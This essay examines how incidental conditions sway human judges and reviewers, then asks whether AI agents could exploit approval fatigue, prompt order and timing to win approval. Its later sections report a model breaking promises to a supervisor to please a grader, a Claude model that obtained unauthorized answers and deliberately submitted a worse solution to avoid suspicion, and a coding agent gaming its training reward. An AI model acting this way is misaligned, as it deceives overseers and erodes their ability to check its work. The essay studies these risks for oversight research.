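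The even wider range that Roodman gives for judges, from zero to 90 percent, is actually for asylum officers, who interview people who come forward on their own, before any judge is involved. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that range among 290 officers across the country. One officer decided 273 Chinese cases and granted asylum in none.

Chance can't explain the spread among the New York judges. Even the judge with the fewest cases had 133, which gives a margin of error of less than 10 percentage points. Differences between the cases are also unlikely to explain it, because immigration courts distribute cases to even out workloads, without regard to the merits of each case. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, adjusted for recorded differences and still found large gaps. In 14 of the 19 courts it examined, applicants who had come forward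 themselves were at least four times as likely to win asylum with the most generous judge as with the harshest.

The spread persisted in the 2023 fiscal year, when individual judges' asylum approval rates in New York's three immigration courts ranged from 13.6 to 96.7 percent, according to Gothamist's *Seeking asylum in NYC*. This range is weaker evidence of differences between the judges themselves, because it combines courts and nationalities, and some judges hear more cases of people in detention.

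A judge's leniency is also fairly predictable. Roodman compared New York judges' grant rates for Chinese applicants with their rates for everyone else and found a strong correlation. Anyone who could choose the judge could therefore pick a lenient or strict one from past records alone.

### Measuring disagreement

*Refugee Roulette* measures inconsistency by counting the officers whose grant rate is more than 50 percent above or below their office's average. By this measure, 3 of 42 officers in one region and 31 of 52 in another were inconsistent on Chinese cases. The average grant rate was 72 percent in the first region and 15 percent in the second. An officer in the first region could not be 50 percent above average, since that would mean granting 108 percent of cases. In the second, any rate above 22.5 percent or below 7.5 percent counted as inconsistent. The measure therefore exaggerates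 the difference in inconsistency between the two regions.

In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, the legal scholar Fischman proposes a measure without this problem: the share of cases that two judges would decide differently. Researchers can't observe this share because only one judge decides each case, but random assignment lets them put limits on it. If one judge grants a share p of cases and the other a share q, they would disagree on at least |p − q| of cases and at most p + q or 2 − p − q, whichever is smaller.

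Two judges who each grant half their cases might agree on everything or on nothing. Fischman gives an example from the US Supreme Court in the 2000s, when Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg did so 62 percent of the time. Those rates show only that the two disagreed in between 33 and 91 percent of cases.

By this rule, the harshest and the most generous of the New York judges would have decided at least 88 percent of Chinese cases differently. The average gap in grant rates between two of the 34 judges is 29 points, so two judges picked at random would disagree, on average, on at least 29 percent of cases. An applicant's average chance across all 34 judges is about 49 percent. Choosing the more generous of two randomly picked judges would raise it to about 63 percent, and choosing freely among all 34 would raise it to 93 percent.

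These figures measure disagreement, which is different from error. Fischman imagines two judges who always agree and are always wrong, then adds a third who is always right. The third judge makes the court less consistent but more accurate. Sending a case to a lenient reviewer might therefore correct a harsh court's mistake, or it might win a grant for a case that should have been denied, and we can't tell which from the grant rates alone.

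Fischman's limits also ignore the details of individual cases. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, by Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), instead uses predictive models to study how extraneous factors influence asylum decisions. The cleanest method is to give several people the same files, as the Indian loan experiment did. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers agreed with one another more when their pay depended on accuracy.

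### Comparing order with the choice of reviewer

Apart from the last three rows, the table shows order effects.

| People judging | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges, all cases | After a grant or after a denial | 0.5 points |
| Asylum judges, similar cases on one day | After a grant or after a denial | 3.3 points |
| Umpires, back-to-back calls | After a strike or after a ball | 1.5 points |
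| Loan officers on flat pay | After an approval or after a rejection | 8 points |
| Middling loan officers on flat pay | After an approval or after a rejection | 23 points |
| Interviewers | After a yes or after a no | Up to 40 percent |
| University graders | Surnames A to E or U to Z | 0.6 marks in 100 |
| Umpires | One umpire or another | About 1 point |
| New York judges, Chinese applicants | One judge or another, on average | 29 points |
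| New York judges, Chinese applicants | Most or least generous judge | 88 points |

For asylum applicants, the difference between two randomly chosen New York judges is about nine times the larger order effect and nearly 60 times the smaller one. It also exceeds the 23 points among loan officers, who had no financial reason to reject anything. It is far larger than any effect in English breast screening, where reversing one reader's order made no detectable difference to the number of cancers found.

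Umpires are the exception. Their strike-calling rates have a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, so one umpire differs from another by about as much as a single umpire's calls change after a strike. Umpires apply a written definition of the strike zone, and cameras can later show when they depart from it. Asylum judges, by contrast, decide whether a stranger's fear of persecution is well founded, and they rarely find out whether they were right.

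But legal judgment does not have to vary as much as it did in New York. *Refugee Roulette* also compares two asylum offices that granted about the same share of applications, 35 and 38 percent, from a group of countries that produce many refugees. In the first office, 6 percent of officers were far from the office's average, compared with 35 percent in the second. The flaw in the measure does not explain this difference, since the two offices had similar averages. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that training and supervision could account for the consistency of the better offices.

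The effect of the previous case on a yes-or-no decision is probably zero to 3 points when the reviewer has some reason to be accurate. It could be several times larger when the reviewer has nothing to gain from the right answer or when the standard is as loose as an interviewer's impression. The effect of choosing one reviewer over another could range from about 1 point, when the rule is precise and someone checks the results, to about 30, when the rule is vague and no one checks.

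## Review load when people check AI agents

AI agents that write software also create review queues. Before running a command or changing a file, an agent can pause and show an approval prompt, which describes the action and lets the user allow or refuse it. A day's work can bring dozens or hundreds of these prompts. Review load is the number of items a reviewer has already judged in a session. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after many routine ones.

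Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but an approval rate can't show it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

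When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single action, users reject 39 percent, so they evidently read some requests. But plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand, and rejecting one is an easy way to ask for changes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. The number of prompts alone therefore can't explain the gap between the 3 percent rejection rate for single actions and the 39 percent rate for plans.

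These rates also leave out actions that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, so the user had no prompt to review.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

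To see whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked on an artificial project and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

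Anthropic does not say how many testers the last two figures are based on, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if only 100 testers saw the command late, the 95 percent interval for the 12-point difference would be roughly 7 to 17 points.

A bigger worry is that the testers who saw the dangerous prompt early may have differed from those who saw it late. Anthropic does not say that it chose the prompt's position at random. If the prompt came after a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 others would mostly be the fastest clickers. Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 30 percent of dangerous commands at any point, while the other half are hurried and refuse 5 percent. Early in the session, the average refusal rate would be 17.5 percent. If only the hurried testers had reached 50 prompts, the rate at that point would be 5 percent, although nobody's behavior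 had changed. The parole study had a similar problem, since how long a case took affected its place in the session. Choosing the position at random would solve this only if every tester stayed long enough to reach it.

### Fatigue, habit or expectation

A real decline could still have several causes. Testers may be tired, in which case they should read better after a rest. They may be clicking out of habit, which would continue after a rest, though a prompt that looked different might break the habit. Or they may have learned that the prompts are safe and decided that reading them wastes time.

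That last response can be sensible. Suppose someone starts out believing that one prompt in 10 is dangerous, about as firmly as if they had already seen one dangerous prompt among 10. After 50 harmless prompts, they should put the risk at about one in 60. They would then normally need stronger evidence of danger to refuse a prompt, which mainly affects borderline cases. This command was clearly dangerous, so most of the testers who approved it had probably not read it, had not understood it, or assumed that nothing in a test project could do harm. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell from its results whether testers became less willing to refuse in general or worse at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

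Review times would help to identify the cause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that attention may be fading if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A better experiment would also help. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe one that compares people who have had an algorithm's help all along with people getting it for the first time. They call the difference in outcome at a given decision the habituation effect. For approval prompts, two groups could do the same coding for an hour, with one answering prompts throughout and the other seeing its first prompt at the end. Both would be tired from the coding, so any difference in refusals would come from the earlier prompts. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt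 with changes in behavior over repeated exposure.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether early experience creates a lasting expectation. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. For each worker, the first three figures were randomly chosen to be either all right or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how well people checked the other seven. But three examples are far fewer than 50, and four of the remaining seven figures were wrong, so anyone who had become overconfident would soon have encountered counterexamples.

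### Paid testers and working developers

The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless. Their skill level is also unclear. They are described as "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

Experts doing realistic work seem to rely on AI less blindly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them. Five of the nine that found it used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly. This is a reason to expect developers to catch more than 13.6 percent of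 dangerous commands in their own projects, though nobody has measured this.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a dangerous command might get more attention than a routine one.

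Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that was not significant. These percentages are higher than those for any single type of action because they count anyone who often skipped close review for at least one of seven types. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 to 36 percent.

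Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. In the article, it announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace most prompts by default, and reported that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The company controlled the study's design and had an interest in a low score for human reviewers. But an outside vendor recorded the refusals, and the human reviewers' score does not depend on how well auto mode works. The 89 percent may not carry over to ordinary use. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, auto mode missed 17 percent. Anthropic conceded then that auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who carefully review every action.

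### Failures that load does not explain

Most of the testers' failures would have happened without a long session. If all 1,053 testers had caught the command at the early rate of 17 percent, the total would have been about 179 instead of 143. The extra 36 are 4 percent of the 910 who missed it. This calculation covers only the decline within a session, because some testers in the early group had probably answered a few prompts already and others may have brought old habits with them.

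In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), showing people fewer approval prompts did not reduce the share of excessive actions they approved. The participants, who had no software background, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions, and approved 40 percent of the excessive ones. For another group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and asked about the other 10, including all seven excessive ones. This group approved 46 percent of the excessive actions.

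People in the second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first, but did not refuse more often. The two groups had only 78 people in total, too few to rule out a modest benefit from fewer prompts, and 18 is a light load compared with 50. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless. In the group that judged everything, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35 percent let it read private messages.

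The information shown in the prompt seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Often the violation was visible only in earlier steps, as when a harmless-looking file contained data the user had said not to send. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

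| Display | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People's ability to tell bad requests from good ones (discrimination) rose from about 1.3 standard deviations with the first display to 1.8 with the last, so the better displays didn't just make people refuse more often. Most of the gain came from adding information. Organizing it added another 8 points, with an interval that included zero. More than half of the bad requests passed under the plainest display, and a long session can't be the reason because no one made more than 12 decisions.

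These volunteers refused 45 percent of bad requests even with that display, far more than Anthropic's testers did, although many of the violations were harder to see. They had more reason to read the requests, because judging them was their whole task and half of them were bad.

People can also work hard at checking and still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that workers caught 82 percent of misprinted figures but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted.

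### Paying people to pay attention

If people don't read because they have nothing to gain, a reward for accuracy might help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, and found no consistent effect. The bonus was small, and many workers may have thought they couldn't win it.

Extra work had a clearer effect. Workers marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in the correct figure each time. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy did not fall. This pattern fits a threshold shift, but it came from the extra work required to object, which is a form of pressure rather than an incidental condition. Workers who had been more skeptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors, so the choice of reviewer affects this kind of checking too.

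Rewarding attention gets harder as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton describes a theoretical result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) generalizes. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a checker who makes effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), at a personal cost of *c*(*e*). If the checker earns a bonus *B* whenever the final answer is right, a little more effort is worthwhile only while

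*B* · *p* · *q*′(*e*) > *c*′(*e*).

The bonus needed to sustain a given effort is therefore proportional to 1/*p*. Suppose a checker would need 10 cents to make up for the effort of reading a request, and reading it catches 80 percent of errors that would otherwise pass. The bonus must then be at least $1.25 per request if one request in 10 is bad (*p* = 0.1), and at least $125 if one in 1,000 is bad. The theory assumes that pay depends only on whether the answer is right and that checkers care only about pay and effort. It can't explain why Beck's bonus failed, because errors in that experiment were common.

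Personal responsibility does not guarantee care either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers whose systems could cause serious harm if they failed reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were also more likely to report approving some actions without close review (70 percent compared with 43). This second difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

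### Why mammography readers did better

People who read mammograms in England showed no clear drop in cancer detection over long sessions, so a long queue and rare targets are not enough to produce results like those of Anthropic's testers.

The readers were experts, but the testers may not have been. The readers also set their own pace. Users can take their time over an approval prompt too, but the work stops until they answer. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Feedback also differs. A missed cancer may come to light when the woman develops symptoms, but a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code. The stakes for a patient are obvious, but evidence from the developers on safety-critical systems suggests that high stakes alone don't make people careful.

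The most important difference is probably that reading images is the mammography reader's job, while a prompt interrupts a developer during other work. This is a judgment, because no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### A model of limited attention

If attention does run down, asking a person about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this with a model in which a program called a guard scores each action for risk, allows the low-scoring ones and refers the rest to a person. After ℓ referrals, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

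r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfect up to C referrals, then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a floor of 20 percent.

In a simplified example, 20 of 200 actions are dangerous and a reviewer can check 25. The guard refers the riskiest-looking actions first, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among those it refers.

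| Actions referred | Dangerous ones referred | Allowed by the guard | Approved by the reviewer | Total getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 19 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Raising referrals from 50 to 200 sends the reviewer four more dangerous actions, but also 146 more harmless ones, which use up the attention needed to catch the dangerous ones. In Turan's own simulation, with 125 actions and the same capacity, the best policy referred 64 percent of actions and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, while referring everything let 57 percent of them through.

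The model contains no data on human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers get worse with load. That idea comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which also used simulated experts but assumed a different curve, in which people improve during a warm-up and then decline. In support of fatigue, the paper cites a radiologist who made a critical error after reading 162 cases in a day, but a single case can't establish how performance changes with load.

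Turan's reviewer also starts out far better than the people Anthropic tested. If the reviewer in the example instead catches 17 percent of dangerous actions among the first 50 referrals and 5 percent after that, 17 or 18 of the 20 get through in every row of the table. The best number of referrals is still 50, but the choice makes little difference because even a fresh reviewer misses most dangerous actions.

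The share of dangerous requests that the testers caught fell from 17 to 5 percent, and differences between fast and slow testers could account for some or all of that fall. The effect of 50 or more routine prompts on a similarly inattentive reviewer is therefore probably between zero and 12 points. For a more attentive reviewer, it could be as much as 25 points. In signal detection terms, the testers' fall is a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, which would take a reviewer who catches half of all dangerous requests down to about 25 percent. No experiment has tested this extrapolation.

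## Which conditions AI systems control, and why one might use them

An AI system can gain from an incidental condition only if it has some control over that condition and people judge its work under it. A courthouse thermostat meets only the first requirement, because it controls the temperature but the judge isn't ruling on its work. A coding agent that decides when to interrupt a developer meets both, because it controls the timing and the developer then rules on its request.

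Agents rarely have sole control over the conditions under which people review their work. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology lab, divide responsibility for these conditions among three groups. The companies that build agents set the technical conditions of review, the organizations that deploy them decide how much time and authority reviewers get, and users can often choose which actions need their permission. An agent can affect only the conditions that these choices leave open.

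### Timing

The clearest overlap is in code editors. Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and runs more than 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that the company trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

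0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so Tab does best to show nothing when *p* is below 25 percent. The same model writes the suggestion, picks the moment and gets its reward from the user's verdict.

So far, the gain seems to come from holding back bad suggestions. The new version of Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If people used both versions equally, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01).

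Other tools take more account of the user. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) used records of programmers working with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, to develop ways to time its suggestions. Copilot already had a filter whose 11 inputs included whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that predicted whether a developer would accept a code suggestion, mainly from the developer's behavior, including typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances. It also used summary measures of the code, such as the number of errors, but not the suggestion itself. When the predicted chance of acceptance was 10 percent or less, the tool showed nothing. Developers accepted 18.4 percent of suggestions before the filter was added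 and 34.2 percent of those shown afterwards.

Simple filtering would produce a little over half of that rise. On test data, the filter removed 41.6 percent of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5 percent of those they had accepted, which would raise the acceptance rate to about 27 percent. The other 7 points may have come from developers being more receptive because the tool interrupted them less, or from their being used to it by then. The study compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine people used the tool regularly.

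### Number, order and the rest

An agent also influences how many requests a person gets. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code returns to manual approvals if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the agent's actions can bring back the prompts that auto mode replaced. Users also affect how many prompts they see, and 62 percent have either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

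Some designs put another program between the agent and the person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents and decides whether a request for human input reaches anyone. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and only about 7 percent of chats lead to an interruption. Such filters reduce the amount people have to review, but adding agents increases it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the combined activity of several agents can exceed what people can check. This can happen even if no person or machine chose it.

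A coding agent also sets the order of its own prompts, because they follow the order of its actions. Other software that orders or assigns cases doesn't have its own work under review. For example, grading software didn't write the essays it put in order, and the bank's system in the loan study didn't submit the applications it assigned.

An AI system's control over calendars or building climate would matter if the people affected were also reviewing its work. For example, an AI assistant might schedule the meeting about its own report, or a system might run an office's heating while the staff there review its code. It is unclear how common either arrangement is.

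| Condition | Who or what sets it | Do people judge the same system's work under it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of code suggestions | Cursor's Tab model | Yes |
| Number of approval prompts | Claude Code, its automated check, Anthropic and the user | Yes |
| Order of approval prompts | Claude Code, through the order of its actions | Yes |
| Order of a grading queue | The grading software's default and the grader | No |
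| Choice of loan officer | The bank's assignment software | No |
| Hour of a meeting | Its organizer, who may use an AI assistant | Only if the assistant's work is on the agenda |
| Room temperature | The building's operator or control system | Only if that system also submits work to the people inside |

### A system that intends the effect

An AI system could influence its reviewer in two ways. In the first, it chooses a condition because it expects that condition to affect the reviewer. To do this, it would need a reason to seek approval itself and some idea of what makes approval more likely.

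Training can give an AI system a reason to use such conditions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a capabilities training run without safety training. During such a run, an automated grader scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had come to follow the grader's preferences over its developer's.

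To find out, they trained pairs of copies on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
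|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late model already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so nearly all of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern also appeared in trivial style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices changed much less in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership.

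This is good evidence that training can make a model pursue a higher score, at least in one training run and on mostly short coding tasks. The grader was a program, so the result does not show that any model tries to exploit a person's tiredness. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's testing that comes closer to human review. A Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This changed the evidence a reviewer would see, but not the reviewer's surroundings.

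A model that intended to use incidental conditions would also have to know which ones work. Much of the research is public, but the most famous findings are among the least reliable. For example, a model that relied on the "hungry judge" study, which reported that judges granted parole more often after meal breaks, would send its requests straight after lunch and might gain nothing.

### A pattern without intent

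Second, a system could learn to use these conditions through training, without any beliefs about reviewers. If training rewards approval, it reinforces whatever the system did before it was approved, including any choice of timing that happened to help win approval.

Suppose a scheduler sends an AI system's requests to a reviewer either in the morning or late in the afternoon. Of every 1,000 requests, 900 are sound and 100 are faulty. The reviewer approves 95 percent of the sound ones at either time, but approves 50 percent of the faulty ones in the morning and 60 percent in the afternoon. (These rates are invented.) The reviewer therefore approves 905 of every 1,000 requests in the morning and 915 in the afternoon.

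The scheduler starts by splitting the requests evenly and at random. After each round, it multiplies each slot's share by that slot's approval rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100 percent. Leaving chance aside, the ratio of afternoon to morning requests therefore grows by a factor of 0.915/0.905, or about 1.011, per round.

| Rounds completed | Sent in the afternoon | All requests approved | Faulty requests approved |
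|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 75% | 91.3% | 57.5% |
| 200 | 90% | 91.4% | 59.0% |
| 300 | 96% | 91.5% | 59.6% |

Nothing in the rule refers to tiredness or even to a reviewer, yet the scheduler ends up sending nearly all its requests in the afternoon. All the extra approvals it gains are for faulty requests.

If the scheduler can see a warning flag on the faulty requests and keeps separate shares for them, the ratio for flagged requests grows by a factor of 0.60/0.50, or 1.2, per round. After about 12 rounds, instead of 200, 90 percent of them go to the afternoon. The sound requests stay evenly split. To an outside observer, this would look like a plan to save bad work for a tired reviewer, although the scheduler follows the same rule as before.

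Changing what the system believes, as Højmark and colleagues did, could tell the two routes apart. A system that intended the effect would switch to mornings as soon as it learned that reviewers had become stricter in the afternoons, while the simple scheduler would go on as before until its approval rates changed.

The scheduler assigns slots at random, so it also runs a randomized experiment, which nobody did with the parole boards. If the hour made no difference, the shares would differ only by chance. This route can therefore exploit only effects that exist, but it can find small ones that researchers have missed. Detecting a gap of one percentage point at two standard errors requires about 6,500 requests in each slot. A developer answering 100 prompts a day would take over four months to fill two slots, while a product with millions of users could fill them in a day.

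### From toy learners to a deployed agent

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind of problem auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change that a learning system causes in its own future data. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner does not act on it, and they showed that changing the training method can reveal it.

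In one test, a program played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised the current round's reward by half a point but lowered the next round's by a full point. The programs trained only on the current round's reward, so they should have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations then often cooperated, although the rewards were the same. Programs that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have the best scores, so the outer loop copied them.

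A different learning method went wrong even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a learner that ignored future rewards still learned to cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time. It rarely changed its move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher, and it wrongly credited the current move for the higher reward. A scheduler could similarly credit the time of day for better results if easy requests happened to arrive in the afternoon.

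Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another learner inherited the benefit of its cooperation. This mostly removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

Something similar has since happened in a real product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it had not written could not count against it. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

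Training on user feedback unintentionally changed how often an agent, Composer, asked its user questions. But Composer benefited because the extra questions let it avoid a verdict, and there is no sign that they tired users and made later approvals easier to get.

### Why it might not happen

A system may know little about the reviewer's state, but a coding agent can count its own prompts, and in Al Awad's filter, typing data helped somewhat in predicting whether a reviewer would accept a suggestion. Slow or broken typing often went with a higher chance of acceptance. That might reflect tiredness or just a natural pause, but a learner rewarded for acceptance would use the pattern either way. The signal was modest. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the filter ranked the accepted one higher about 73 percent of the time.

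A more serious objection to the unintended route is that the reward may not depend on timing at all. Jackson and colleagues note in their account of Tab that most other providers of language models train on fixed datasets or use paid raters. A model cannot control when those raters work, so its timing habits cannot raise its score. Approval clicks may also never enter the training data. Even then, a company that tests several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the most approvals acts as an outer loop, much like the one in Krueger's experiment.

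The company's choice of measure also matters. Cursor compared versions of Composer partly by whether an edit stayed in the codebase. A tired developer may accept a bad edit in the evening and remove it the next morning, so this measure rewards catching people at a weak moment less than a count of accepted edits would.

Finally, there are easier ways to get a good score. Composer also learned to make a deliberately invalid tool call (a request to read a file or run a command) on tasks it would probably fail, because the company was discarding examples with invalid calls from training. An agent that writes its own approval prompts can also influence its overseers by changing what the prompts display. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed that this can matter far more than most effects of timing, which are a few points at best.

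This is a good reason to doubt that a system deliberately seeking approval would start with timing. It is a weaker reason to doubt that training could produce the habit unintentionally, because training can reinforce several habits at once. But habits that bring only small gains are learned slowly, and Cursor's engineers say the signal from users is noisy enough to require large batches of data.

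A search of research preprints found no documented case of an AI system arranging reviewers' conditions to gain approval for work they would otherwise have rejected. The search did not cover news or incident reports, which may describe one. The timing filters come closest, but their designers built them openly to spare users unwanted suggestions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that training could reinforce the effects of weak oversight, and proposes tracking whether an agent's style shifts as its users tire. The same tracking could show whether the agent tends to make its weaker requests late in a session.

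## An estimate of the total influence

An AI system gains approvals from an incidental condition only if several premises hold at once:

- The system, or the process that trains it, sets the condition.
- The condition really changes people's judgments.
- The change has a known direction, or at least a steady one that training can find.
- The change falls on decisions that matter.
- Nothing later cancels it.

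If any of the five premises fails, the gain is zero or close to it. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The premises are not quite independent, though. If training has taught a scheduler to favor late afternoons, for example, that is some evidence that the hour affects reviewers, and in which direction.

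Heat is an unlikely source of influence, because agents rarely control a building's temperature and the effect of hot days on judges mostly disappeared in larger samples. The order and number of approval prompts are more plausible sources, because a coding agent influences both and there is at least some evidence that both affect people.

A system that wanted approvals would have to know which way its own reviewers lean when they are tired. This is an obstacle because the direction can differ between jobs. Nurses on the Scottish helpline referred more callers the longer they had gone without a break, while mammography readers in England recalled fewer women as a session went on. Tired reviewers of approval prompts probably lean toward "approve", which is both the quickest answer and the usual one.

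Order effects are also limited because one request's gain depends on another's loss. To use the 3.3-point gap that Chen and colleagues found among similar asylum cases, a system would need a refusal just before its target request. This could help a system seeking one particular approval, but it does little for one seeking as many as possible.

A later check can also cancel the effect if the decision can be reversed, which is usually possible after a bad edit but not after a password has leaked.

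No study has measured all of these links together. The calculations that follow are therefore illustrations, which combine separate findings about different people.

### From a shifted threshold to a changed verdict

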